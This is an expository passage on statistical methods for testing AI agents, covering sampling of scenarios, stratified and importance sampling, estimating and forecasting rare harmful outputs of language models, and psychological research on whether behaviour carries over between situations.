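Running the same 40 scenarios more often hardly helps, because even with unlimited runs the effective sample size would not exceed 40 / 0.5 = 80. Spreading the 1,000 runs over 200 scenarios, with five runs each, would raise it to 333, and running 1,000 different scenarios once each would give the full 1,000. Repeated runs are still needed to estimate ρ and to tell whether a particular scenario fails always or only sometimes.

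Treating scenarios as fixed is correct if the conclusion concerns only those scenarios. A company that wants to know whether its assistant still fails on 40 known problems can count all 1,000 runs. A comparison of two agents on the same 40 scenarios can also be more precise than an effective sample size of 77 implies, because a hard scenario may be hard for both. Its precision depends on how much the difference between the agents varies from one scenario to the next. The formula also assumes that the 40 scenarios are a random sample. If the tester wrote down the first 40 that came to mind, the figure of 77 applies only to the kinds of scenarios that tester tends to think of.

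### Where the situations come from

A random draw requires a sampling frame. In research on daily life, experience sampling with prompts at random times is the closest thing to Brunswik's method. Researchers don't have to follow participants around, so a study can include hundreds of people.

Random prompts sample moments, however, so they are more likely to catch long situations than short ones. Suppose a student's day includes one three-hour exam and six five-minute conversations. A prompt is six times as likely to arrive during the exam as during all the conversations combined. A researcher who wants each type's share of situations must weight each sampled situation in inverse proportion to its length. Short situations may also be missing altogether. If a student's opportunities to cheat fill ten minutes of a 16-hour day, six random prompts a day will catch such an opportunity about once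 every 16 days. People also tend to ignore prompts while they are driving, arguing or sitting an exam, so the situations that go unreported are not a random selection.

Wearable cameras can record situations that people would not think to report. Rauthmann and Sherman advise against asking participants for the cues in a situation, because participants will probably report their interpretations instead, and suggest using software to detect the cues in a stream of photographs. But a photograph of an exam room does not show how much the exam matters to the wearer. People may also behave better with a camera running, or switch it off, in the situations that interest a researcher studying honesty.

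Using existing records takes less work. Dhami and colleagues describe how Anderson and Schooler (1991) studied what information people need to recall, using 25 hours of children's conversations, two years of front-page headlines from the *New York Times* and three years of Anderson's email. Each collection covers many occasions, but only from one part of life. For an AI system, the obvious records are logs of past conversations. OpenAI used such logs for its forecasts, but left out several kinds of use. The tester must also decide whether to sample conversations or customers. In a random sample of conversations, a customer who writes every day counts about 30 times as much as one who writes once a month. That weighting is right for estimating how often conversations go wrong, but not how many customers have a bad experience.

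Experts can list situations that no log contains, such as those that will arise when a new product goes on sale. But they tend to remember unusual cases, and their lists rarely include reliable frequencies, so it often makes sense to combine experts' lists with logs. When Hammond and his colleagues studied how 21 engineers judge highway safety, experts on the subject named ten features that mattered. The researchers then used the highway department's records to get eight of these features for 40 real highways, and measured the other two from videotapes. An AI tester could similarly ask experts which types of situation to include and use logs to find out how common each type is.

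### Stratified sampling and operational profiles

A simple random sample contains each type in roughly the proportion in which it occurs, so it may include very few situations of a rare type. In *stratified sampling*, the tester decides how many situations of each type to test and draws them at random within the type. The overall rate is then the usual weighted sum. If type k receives nₖ tests, the typical error of the result (its standard error) is

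√(Σₖ wₖ² pₖ(1 − pₖ) / nₖ)

The shop's AI assistant shows how the choice of nₖ matters. Routine messages made up 90% of its use, unclear ones 9% and pressing ones 1%. It failed on 1%, 5% and 40% of them, respectively. The tester can run at most 1,000 tests.

| How the tester divides 1,000 tests | Routine / unclear / pressing | Typical error, overall rate | Typical error, pressing messages |
|---|---|---|---|
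| Simple random sample | about 900 / 90 / 10 | 0.41 points | about 15 points |
| In proportion to use | 900 / 90 / 10 | 0.39 points | 15 points |
| Best for the overall rate | 785 / 172 / 43 | 0.36 points | 7.5 points |
| Equal numbers | 333 / 333 / 334 | 0.50 points | 2.7 points |

Stratifying in proportion to use improves the overall estimate only slightly. The overall estimate is most precise when the number of tests for each type is proportional to wₖ√(pₖ(1 − pₖ)), so a type gets more tests if it is common or if its outcomes are hard to predict. Giving each type the same number of tests makes the overall estimate somewhat worse but the estimate for pressing messages far better. The tester in the earlier example, who gave each type the same number of scenarios, reported a failure rate of 15.3% instead of 1.75% only because they averaged the results without weights.

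The accuracy of the overall estimate then depends on the weights. If the tester believes that pressing messages make up 2% of use and routine ones 89%, the estimate will centre on 2.14%, which is off by 0.39 points. That error is about as large as the typical sampling error with 1,000 tests, and running a million tests would not reduce it.

Software engineers work out such weights with an *operational profile*, a list of the things users do with a system and the probability of each. John Musa's article *Operational Profiles in Software-Reliability Engineering* (1993) builds one in stages, from types of customer to users, system modes, functions and individual operations. The tester multiplies the shares from each stage. If 5% of the shop's messages come from trade customers, and 20% of those press for a discount that the rules forbid, such requests make up 1% of all messages. Working in stages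 lets the tester update one figure when something changes, such as the 5% if the shop doubles its trade business, without reclassifying every message.

### When testing by type beats random testing

Some testers mainly want to find failures, so that someone can fix them. Software engineers have long debated whether they should then divide the possible inputs into types and test each one, which they call *partition testing*, or draw inputs at random from the whole range of use. With n random tests, the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − (1 − R)ⁿ, where R is the overall failure rate. With nₖ tests of each type, it is

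1 − (1 − p₁)^n₁ × (1 − p₂)^n₂ × …

Suppose the shop's tester can run only 30 tests and compares drawing 30 messages at random with drawing ten of each type. The overall failure rate is 1.75% in every row of this table, but the failures are distributed differently across the message types.

| Where the assistant fails | 30 random tests | 10 tests of each type |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly on rarer types (1%, 5% and 40%) | 41% | 99.7% |
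| Equally often on every type | 41% | 41% |
| Only on routine messages | 41% | 18% |

Partition testing does very well in the first case because the pressing messages form a small type with a high failure rate. In the last case, the tester uses 20 of the 30 tests on messages that the assistant always handles correctly. An assistant could easily behave this way if its developers had trained it heavily on difficult messages and neglected the ordinary ones.

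Hamlet and Taylor, in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (1990), found that dividing inputs into types usually helped little unless it isolated the failures in types where they were common. Weyuker and Jeng, in *Analyzing Partition Testing Strategies* (1991), showed that partition testing can be better than, worse than or as good as random testing, depending on how the failures are spread across the types. They also showed that it is never worse if all types are equally common and receive the same number of tests. The same holds for types of different sizes if the tester divides the tests in proportion to use, but the gain may be small. With 100 tests of the shop's assistant, split 90, 9 and 1 among the types, the chance of finding a failure is 85%, against 83% for random testing.

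To gain much more than that, a tester has to guess correctly which types are likely to have failures and give those types extra tests. Some random tests are still useful even when the guess is good, because they can reveal failures in messages that everyone assumed were safe.

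## Estimating failures too rare to appear in an ordinary sample

The shop's assistant breaks the rules often enough for a few hundred tests to reveal it. Suppose the shop also worries that the assistant might give one customer's address to another. The tester tries 10,000 randomly drawn messages, and this never happens. If the true rate is 1 in 50,000, the tester had an 82% chance of seeing no leaks, but at a million messages a month, the assistant would leak about 20 addresses.

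### What zero failures prove

If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n trials all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For small p, the chance is close to e^(−np), which equals 5% when np = ln 20, or about 3. The limit is therefore

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 10,000 clean messages, the limit is 3 in 10,000, because any higher rate would have produced at least one leak more than 95% of the time. To lower the limit to 1 in 100,000, the tester needs about 300,000 clean messages. If there is one leak, the tester needs about 474,000 messages in total.

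Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A test of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of including one. If it includes none, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 per million, which is 30 times the true rate.

The rule assumes independent trials. In the earlier example of 40 scenarios run 25 times each, the 1,000 runs were equivalent to about 77 independent ones, so seeing no failures would give an upper limit of 3.9% on the failure rate, not 0.3%. A tester who sees no failures can't estimate how similar the runs of a scenario are, and has to assume a value.

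The rule of three also assumes that the tester notices every failure. If a grader catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n. Williams and colleagues allowed for missed cases when they audited about 700,000 responses for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that they would reliably notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. They could therefore rule out only kinds more common than about 2.9 per 100,000. The rule of three would have given a limit of 0.43 per 100,000 for a kind that never appeared.

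False alarms also distort the estimate. If a grader wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 good answers and the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, about ten of every eleven flags are false. Someone has to check the flags by hand, or the estimate will be eleven times too high.

The same problem arose with driverless cars before it did with language models. Roughly one person dies on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take almost 14 years to cover that distance. Estimating a similar death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or nearly 10 billion miles, which the same fleet would need more than 400 years to drive.

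Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, estimate that self-driving cars would have to be driven hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety, depending on what the developer wants to show about deaths and injuries. They conclude that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence, that developers need new ways to test safety, and that regulation will have to adapt. Developers also change the software during testing, so many of the miles would be driven by versions that are no longer sold.

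### Oversampling with correction

A tester can find more failures by drawing dangerous situations more often than they occur, then correcting for it. Let p(x) be the probability of situation x in ordinary use, q(x) its probability in the test, and f(x) either 1 if the agent fails in it or 0 if it does not. The overall failure rate is

R = Σₓ p(x) f(x) = Σₓ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × f(x)

so the tester can draw n situations from q and calculate

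R̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] f(xᵢ)

In *importance sampling*, a failure in a situation that is 50 times as common in the test as in use counts as one fiftieth of a failure. The estimate is right on average if every situation in which the agent can fail in use has some chance of appearing in the test, and the tester knows the ratio p/q for each failure.

An estimate can be right on average but useless if it is usually much too low and occasionally enormous. This happens when the test rarely draws a kind of failure that is common in use, because each such failure then gets a very large weight. In theory, the ideal test draws only failures, in proportion to how often they occur in use. Every draw would then contribute exactly R, the failure rate, but setting up such a test would require already knowing R and all the failures.

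Suppose 1% of the shop's messages ask about someone else's order, and the assistant leaks an address in 2% of these and in 0.001% of all other messages. The overall rate is about 21 leaks per 100,000 messages. In 10,000 messages drawn at random, the tester expects about two leaks. The relative standard error of the estimated rate (the typical error as a share of the true rate) is 69%, and about one such test in eight finds no leak at all.

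If the tester instead draws 5,000 messages from each part, the relative standard error falls to 23%:

| Messages | Share of use | Leak rate | Tests | Leaks expected in the test | Weight of each leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About someone else's order | 1% | 2% | 5,000 | 100 | 0.02 |
| All others | 99% | 0.001% | 5,000 | 0.05 | 1.98 |

This is ordinary stratified sampling, with p/q constant within each part. About 83% of the remaining variance comes from the ordinary messages. In 95 out of 100 runs of 10,000 tests, the tester finds no leak among these messages and gets an estimate near 20 per 100,000, which is slightly low. In the other five runs, a single leak with a weight of 1.98 roughly doubles the estimate. The best possible split of the 10,000 tests, with about 3,100 for the risky messages, only reduces the error from 23% to 22%.

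The tester doesn't know the true rates. If 5,000 ordinary messages produce no leaks, the leak rate among ordinary messages could still be as high as about 60 per 100,000, nearly three times the actual overall rate. So although the tester has measured the risky messages well, they can't rule out that most leaks happen in ordinary ones.

Engineers have used the same method to test driverless cars. Shuo Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained the vehicles around a test car to attempt dangerous manoeuvres more often than real drivers do, then weighted the results by how likely those manoeuvres are in real traffic. This avoids many uneventful miles of testing, but the estimate depends on the model of real traffic. If drivers cut in twice as often as the model assumes, the estimate will include only half of the crashes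 that cutting in causes.

### Rare answers and rare prompts

A language model's answers are partly random, so the same prompt can produce a safe answer thousands of times and then a harmful one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it was sampled 10,000 times per request.

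To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, they made an unsafe version of each model by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to its internal activity. They sampled answers from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. For example, an answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the original and 1 in 100 under the unsafe version gets a weight of 0.01. They can calculate this ratio exactly because a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer. They matched the estimates from ordinary sampling using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

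That comparison only covers failures common enough for ordinary sampling to find. For one request to the model Phi-4, the importance-sampling estimate was 5 in a trillion, which is too low to check with 10,000 ordinary samples. The method also requires access to the model's internal workings. A second model judged which answers were harmful.

The probability of failure depends heavily on how a request is worded. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each request, with no attempt to trick the models. The most harmful rewording of that Phi-4 request had an estimated 1.5 in 1,000 probability of producing a harmful response. Even a perfect estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to the failure rate in use, where people phrase their requests differently.

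Importance sampling is harder to apply to prompts, because nobody knows the exact probability that a customer will send a particular message. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) avoids this problem by defining the distribution of prompts mathematically. In small language models, importance sampling gave better estimates than extrapolating from the models' internal activations, and both did better than drawing prompts at random.

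Another method breaks a rare event into steps. Suppose one prompt in ten produces an answer longer than 500 words, one in ten of those produces more than 1,000, and one in ten of those produces more than 2,000. The probability of an answer longer than 2,000 words is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. At each step, the tester keeps the prompts with the longest answers and generates variations of them in a way that preserves their relative probabilities. Estimating three probabilities of 1 in 10 takes far fewer trials than estimating one of 1 in 1,000.

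*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used this method to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers, with as few as 200 trials. The method requires only the models' answers, so it also works on commercial models. But a mathematical procedure assembled the prompts from another model's vocabulary, and changing that other model changed the estimates substantially. The paper therefore presents its probabilities as a basis for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

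*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to answers the model is still writing. The method repeatedly shifts sampling effort towards the unfinished answers that seem most likely to end in a failure. All the answers come from the original model, so the method doesn't require building an unsafe one.

### Forecasting from near-failures

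Most of these methods make the agent fail many times during the test, which may be dangerous if the failures are severe. Forecasting from near-failures avoids this. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give each prompt an *elicitation probability*, the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that has produced only safe answers may still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000. The method has four steps:

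1. Draw a sample of prompts from the same source as those in deployment, and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to the score that only one prompt in n exceeds, −(log n + b)/a, and convert it back into a probability.

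In an invented example, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has one above 0.1%. The line through these two points predicts that one prompt in 10,000 has a probability above 0.56%, and one in 100,000 has one above 2.1%. A tester with 1,000 prompts can therefore forecast the highest elicitation probability among 100,000.

The straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, which makes the line approximately straight at high scores.

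The method was tested on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, however, and in absolute terms the average error was less than two percentage points. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

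These tests mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because calculating that takes little computation. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers and checked them for a key word, the forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. No forecast covered more than 1,000 times as many prompts as the sample, whereas a popular assistant may receive billions of prompts. The researchers also took the test and deployment prompts from the same source, so they didn't examine what happens when users change.

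*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies two ways the forecast can fail even without such a change. The line may bend beyond the sample, or the sample may lack a rare kind of prompt that causes the worst failures, in which case the line describes only the other prompts. If such prompts make up 0.32% of the total, a sample of 44 has an 87% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one.

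They tested the method on real user prompts that the dataset's moderation labels marked as toxic, and measured the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the worst size for each model, the true value was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

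This is a harsh test, because Schwarzer and Niekum used only 44 prompts for these forecasts and reported each model's worst size. With 5,000 prompts and other measures, such as answer length, the forecasts were too high on average for four of the five measures. The method can therefore err in either direction, and a tester cannot tell which from the sample alone. Schwarzer and Niekum also propose training the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. This worked well in artificial tasks, but they have tried it only on models much smaller than the leading ones.

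Angell and colleagues combined the two approaches. They used importance sampling to estimate elicitation probabilities, then forecast the worst prompt in a larger set. They estimated the probabilities for 30% of their 7,725 rewordings and accurately forecast those of the other 70%. But they divided the rewordings at random, so the larger set probably consisted almost entirely of new versions of requests that also appeared in the smaller one. Forecasting the effect of these is much easier than forecasting the effect of requests that nobody has thought of.

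### What a search for failures can show

Many safety tests search for failures instead of sampling situations. A person or program tries something, then uses the result to try to make a failure more likely on the next attempt. One confirmed failure is often enough for a developer to start working on a fix, and it refutes any claim that the agent never behaves that way.

A successful search doesn't show how often the failure occurs in use. If a tester makes 10,000 attempts and 50 succeed, 0.5% is the success rate of that search, and a more skilful tester might succeed 500 times with the same agent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) stresses that finding a failure and estimating its probability are separate tasks. Importance sampling also concentrates on failures, but the tester knows how much more often each situation appears in the test than in use.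 When a search keeps adapting to its own results, the tester usually can't calculate that ratio.

Jones and colleagues note that a search can find failures too rare to come up in practice, and can also miss common ones by looking in the wrong place. An unsuccessful search is therefore hard to interpret. The rule of three doesn't apply, because 10,000 attempts chosen by one tester are not 10,000 independent draws from ordinary use. An unsuccessful search is better evidence if the same search reliably finds failures planted in a similar agent.

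A tester can sometimes get a minimum failure rate from a search by checking how common the discovered situation is. Suppose a search finds that the shop's assistant leaks an address in 30% of conversations in which a customer mentions a shared delivery. If 1 message in 50,000 in the logs mentions one, these messages alone produce 0.6 leaks per 100,000 messages. The overall rate may be much higher, because other messages can cause leaks too.

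Past frequencies are a poor guide to future failures when people are trying to make the agent fail. A request that makes an assistant reveal addresses may never have appeared in the logs, but once one person discovers it and posts it online, thousands of others can copy it. For deliberate misuse, it is more useful to measure the time and skill needed to find a request that works.

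## Measuring whether behaviour carries over between situations

A tester with results from several types of situation can check whether an agent's behaviour in one type helps predict its behaviour in another. Psychologists have been checking this in people for about a century. They have often disagreed because "consistent behaviour" can mean three different things: that agents keep their rank order from one type of situation to the next, that the average level of the behaviour stays the same, or that each agent's own pattern of ups and downs recurs.

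### Three questions and their measures

Suppose three students each do a 20-question quiz and a 20-question homework sheet in autumn, and do the same again in spring. This invented table shows how many answers each of them copied:

| | Quiz, autumn | Homework, autumn | Quiz, spring | Homework, spring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 10 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Leo | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Ada | 2 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
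| Average | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The measure of rank order is the correlation, across agents, between scores in two types of situation. Here it is −1, because the student who copies most in quizzes copies least in homework. This is what psychologists usually mean by a cross-situational consistency coefficient. A tester with only one agent can't calculate it.

The measure of level is the difference between the two averages, which here is zero. A school that looked only at averages would conclude that it makes no difference whether students work in class or at home, although it matters a great deal for Mia and Ada. *Making Multimethod Latent State–Trait Models for Random and Fixed Situations Accessible* (2025) describes a statistical model that estimates how much each person's behaviour changes between two settings, in its example online and offline. The mean of those changes shows whether people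 in general behave differently online, and their variance shows how much the change differs from person to person.

To measure whether a pattern recurs, the tester computes a profile for each student, which is the student's score in each type of situation minus the average for that type. Mia's profile is +4 for quizzes and −4 for homework. The tester then correlates each student's autumn profile with their spring profile. In the table, every student's profile is the same in autumn and spring. Real studies need more than two types of situation, because any two profiles of two points correlate perfectly, positively or negatively, unless one of them is flat.

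So these students don't keep their rank order, but their average level stays the same and their patterns recur. The average level can also change while rank order holds, as in the textbook example of the party and the queue, where people talk less in the queue but their ranking by talkativeness stays roughly the same.

### The 0.30 ceiling

Early research was mostly about rank order. Hartshorne and May gave thousands of schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie or steal in different settings, and checked whether the children who were honest in one setting were also the honest ones in another. Mischel reviewed their work and several similar studies in 1968. According to Fleeson's *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004), the correlations were consistently no higher than about 0.3 to 0.4. Mischel's critique also covered correlations between people's scores on personality tests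 and their behaviour, which W. W. Norton's chapter says were seldom above 0.30, or at most 0.40.

If the correlation is 0.3 and scores follow a bell curve, whichever of two people talks more at a party has about a 60% chance of also talking more somewhere else, compared with 50% if there were no correlation. Fleeson concludes that the most talkative people at a party are not likely to be the most talkative in a seminar. The textbook's claim about the party and the queue needs a much higher correlation. Some other behaviour may carry over less than talking does. According to the chapter, expressive behaviour, such as how loudly someone speaks, tends to carry over better than attempts to achieve something, such as impressing a stranger.

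Defenders of traits replied that a correlation of 0.40 is not small. If half of all trainees succeed, an employer who predicts which ones will succeed using a test that correlates 0.40 with success can expect to be right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Higher places are well known to be colder, yet the correlation between a weather station's height above sea level and its average temperature is only −0.34.

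The measured effects of situations were also limited, though critics had assumed that situations must explain whatever traits did not. In 1983, David Funder, who wrote the textbook chapter, and Daniel Ozer reanalysed some of the most famous experiments on the power of situations and expressed the results as correlations. Helping someone in distress had a correlation of −0.39 with being in a hurry and −0.38 with the number of bystanders. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which an authority figure told participants to give another person electric shocks, obedience had a correlation of 0.42 with how isolated the victim was and 0.36 with how close the authority figure stood. A later review of social psychology found that the typical effect of a situation was only 0.21, with about two thirds of effects between 0.06 and 0.36.

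This is a good answer to the claim that a correlation of 0.4 proves traits unimportant and situations powerful, but it doesn't show that traits and situations matter equally. The size of an experimental effect depends partly on how much the experimenter makes the conditions differ, and putting people in more of a hurry might have had a bigger effect. Each of these correlations also describes one feature of a situation, whereas a party and a seminar differ in dozens. To compare people with situations as a whole, a researcher has to observe the same people in many situations and split up the variation in their behaviour, as generalizability theory does.

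### What happens when researchers average

Seymour Epstein argued in 1979 that psychologists had been asking too much of single acts and should compare people's averages over many occasions instead. The mathematics is older than the dispute. If single observations have an average correlation of r with each other, the *Spearman-Brown formula* gives the correlation between two averages of n observations each:

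rₙ = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If single observations correlate at 0.3, averages of five should correlate at 0.68, averages of ten at 0.81 and averages of twenty at 0.90. Any correlation above zero will approach 1 if enough observations are averaged. Averages can therefore correlate highly even when single acts correlate very weakly, so a reader needs to know how many observations went into each average.

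In *Successful Outcomes, Fulfilment, and Positive Affect* (2026), a study of *eustress*, or beneficial stress, participants' average ratings over 20 challenging situations had a reliability of 0.81, although the rank order of participants differed greatly from one situation to another. That reliability implies a correlation of only about 0.18 between any two situations, on average.

In a 2001 experience-sampling study, Fleeson asked participants to rate their current behaviour on the Big Five several times a day for a few weeks. A typical person's behaviour varied from moment to moment about as much as their mood did, and more than average behaviour varied between people. But the same people's averages for one week correlated at around 0.9 with their averages for another, among the highest correlations in psychology. *How Stable, Really?* (2022) describes later studies by Fleeson and Gallagher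 with the same outcome, in which typical people regularly showed most levels of most kinds of behaviour.

These two findings follow from each other, although they look contradictory. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* (Bauditz, Gander and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that between 18% and 33% of the variation in such ratings is between people, with the rest within each person. The between-person share is also the expected correlation between ratings from two randomly chosen moments. If each week contains 35 ratings, the Spearman-Brown formula then predicts a correlation of 0.88 to 0.95 between weekly averages, which matches what Fleeson found.

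The amount of variation within one person differs between groups of people. *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?* (2021) reports that differences between people accounted for 54% to 67% of the variation in trait-related experiences, and 31% to 55% of the variation in behaviour. Weekly averages of these experiences correlated at 0.93 to 0.96. Older people may have more settled habits, or their days may be more alike.

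That second possibility is a problem for the whole method. Two ordinary weeks contain much the same mix of work, meals and television, so a correlation of 0.9 between them shows that people's average behaviour stays similar relative to other people's when their circumstances don't change much, but not that someone would keep the same rank after moving to a new job in a new city. People also rated themselves, and anyone who tends to give high ratings will probably do so in both weeks, which would raise the correlation.

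Diener and Larsen (1984) compared people's responses across situations as well as over time, using reports from 3,512 randomly chosen occasions in the lives of 42 people. Single responses were rarely very consistent, but people's average levels tended to be highly stable over time and highly consistent between situations. People who were more consistent across one pair of situations also tended to be more consistent across others. These results are better evidence for broad traits than a comparison of two weeks, although the sample was small and the data were self-reported.

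### Splitting the variation

*Generalizability theory* estimates how much of the variation in test scores comes from agents, how much from situations and how much from the combination of the two. As *Enhancing generalizability theory with mixed‐effects models for heteroscedasticity in psychological measurement* (2026) sets it out, when every agent faces every situation once, each score is a sum:

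score = overall average + agent effect + situation effect + remainder

Mia's rating of 9 for the exam was a sum of this kind. It combined the overall average, her own tendency to rate high, the exam's tendency to get high ratings, and a remainder. In a test, the remainder contains chance, measurement error and the *interaction*, which is how differently this agent reacts to this situation from other agents. As with the ratings, a single observation per agent and situation can't separate the interaction from chance and error. The variances of the parts add up to the total variance.

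Suppose the variance is 0.20 for agents, 0.20 for situations and 0.60 for the remainder. If all the agents face the same n situations, the reliability of their rank order is

G = 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.60/n)

The situation variance isn't included in G because a hard situation lowers everyone's score equally and leaves the order unchanged. With one situation, G is 0.20/0.80, or 0.25, close to the correlations Mischel found. With ten situations, it is 0.20/0.26, or 0.77.

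If the tester wants to know an agent's actual level, it matters whether the test happened to include hard situations. *Beyond classical metrics* (2026) calls the measure for this the dependability coefficient. It counts the situation variance as error too:

Φ = 0.20 / (0.20 + (0.20 + 0.60)/n)

For ten situations, this is 0.20/0.28, or 0.71. *Dependability of preservice clinical teaching scores using Generalizability Theory* (2026) explains that G is for relative decisions and Φ is for judgements against a fixed standard. A school needs a high G to give a prize to its best trainee teacher, and a high Φ to pass every trainee above a set mark. If each agent faces a different set of situations, Φ is the right coefficient even for a ranking, because some agents will have had an easier test.

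| Situations in the test | Rank order (G) | Absolute level (Φ) | Correlation with one act in a new situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The last column shows why averaging improves predictions of an agent's average much more than predictions of its next act. Lengthening the test cancels out peculiar reactions and chance events among the situations tested, but the next act will still depend on the agent's peculiar reaction to that situation and on chance. Even predictions based on every agent's true average would have a correlation of only 0.50 with a single act, and would explain 25% of the differences between agents in that situation.

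*A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) compares a person's average behaviour to climate and their behaviour in a particular situation to weather. Knowing that San Francisco is generally cooler than Los Angeles is useful, but that alone is a poor basis for forecasting tomorrow's temperature. An employer hiring someone for years can reasonably care about average behaviour, but someone deciding whether to leave a particular child alone with an answer key on Friday needs to predict what that child will do then.

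All these coefficients also depend on who takes the test. If a school admits only students with a good record for honesty, the agent variance might fall from 0.20 to 0.05. The same ten situations would then give a G of 0.45 instead of 0.77, even though no student's behaviour became less consistent. If nobody ever cheated, everyone would be perfectly consistent, but the coefficient would be undefined because there would be no differences to correlate. A low coefficient is evidence that the test doesn't separate these agents well, but it doesn't by itself show that their behaviour is erratic.

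### Mischel and Peake's reply to Epstein

Averaging over occasions and averaging over types of situation have different effects, and the dispute with Epstein turned on this. Suppose the tester repeats every situation type several times and finds that the 0.60 consists of 0.30 for interaction, which recurs whenever the same agent meets the same type, and 0.30 for chance. Here is what two averages of ten observations each would give:

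| What the tester compares | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Ten occasions of one type with ten more of the same type | 0.94 |
| Ten occasions of one type with ten of another type | 0.38 |
| One occasion each of ten types with one each of ten other types | 0.77 |

The first row shows stability, which is excellent. But the figure in the second row would never exceed 0.40, even with unlimited repetition, because repeating a type of situation averages out chance variation but not the interaction between person and situation. A correlation of 0.94 obtained by averaging over days may therefore show only that people do the same thing in the same circumstances.

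Mischel and Philip Peake made this point against Epstein in 1982, using observations of 63 students at Carleton College. Other undergraduates had suggested which behaviour counted as conscientious at the college and where to observe it, such as classrooms, dormitories and the library. Observers then recorded each student's behaviour repeatedly over a semester.

The study also tested a proposal by Daryl Bem and Andrea Allen (1974) that people who consider themselves consistent on a trait would behave consistently across situations. At Carleton, students who saw themselves as consistently conscientious were no more consistent across situations than other students. Their behaviour was more stable within the same type of situation, however, which may be what people have in mind when they call themselves consistent.

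Epstein's supporters were right that averaging behaviour over enough different types of situation produces a reliable overall score, and Mischel and Shoda accept that such scores show real differences between people. But they object that averaging treats the interaction between person and situation as noise. If an agent's distinctive reactions to a type of situation recur, they can help predict its behaviour in such situations, which an overall average predicts poorly.

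### If-then profiles at a summer camp

In a 1994 study, Yuichi Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright looked for such recurring reactions at a six-week residential summer camp. The children were aged 7 to 13. They had emotional disturbances, according to *Situation-specific profiles of verbal aggression for two children*, a Macmillan textbook figure based on the study. Observers watched each child unobtrusively for an average of 167 hours and recorded behaviour such as verbal aggression, whining and compliance.

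Earlier researchers had mostly defined situations by place and activity, such as woodwork or the dining hall. Mischel and Shoda thought that even very stable behaviour in woodwork would be of little use for predicting anything outside it. They wanted types that recur in many places, and they took them from the way people at the camp talked about each other. The procedure had four steps:

1. Interviewers asked children and staff to tell them everything about a particular child, "so I will know him as well as you do".
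2. From the recordings, the researchers picked out the phrases that limited a description to certain circumstances, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses".
3. A cluster analysis of these phrases found two main features, which were whether the encounter was pleasant or unpleasant and whether the other person was an adult or a child.
4. The researchers chose examples that mattered to people at the camp, came up in many different activities and were easy for an observer to record.

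This produced five types of situation: another child teases, provokes or threatens the child; another child makes friendly contact; an adult warns the child; an adult praises the child; or an adult orders a "time out", a short ban from the group's activity.

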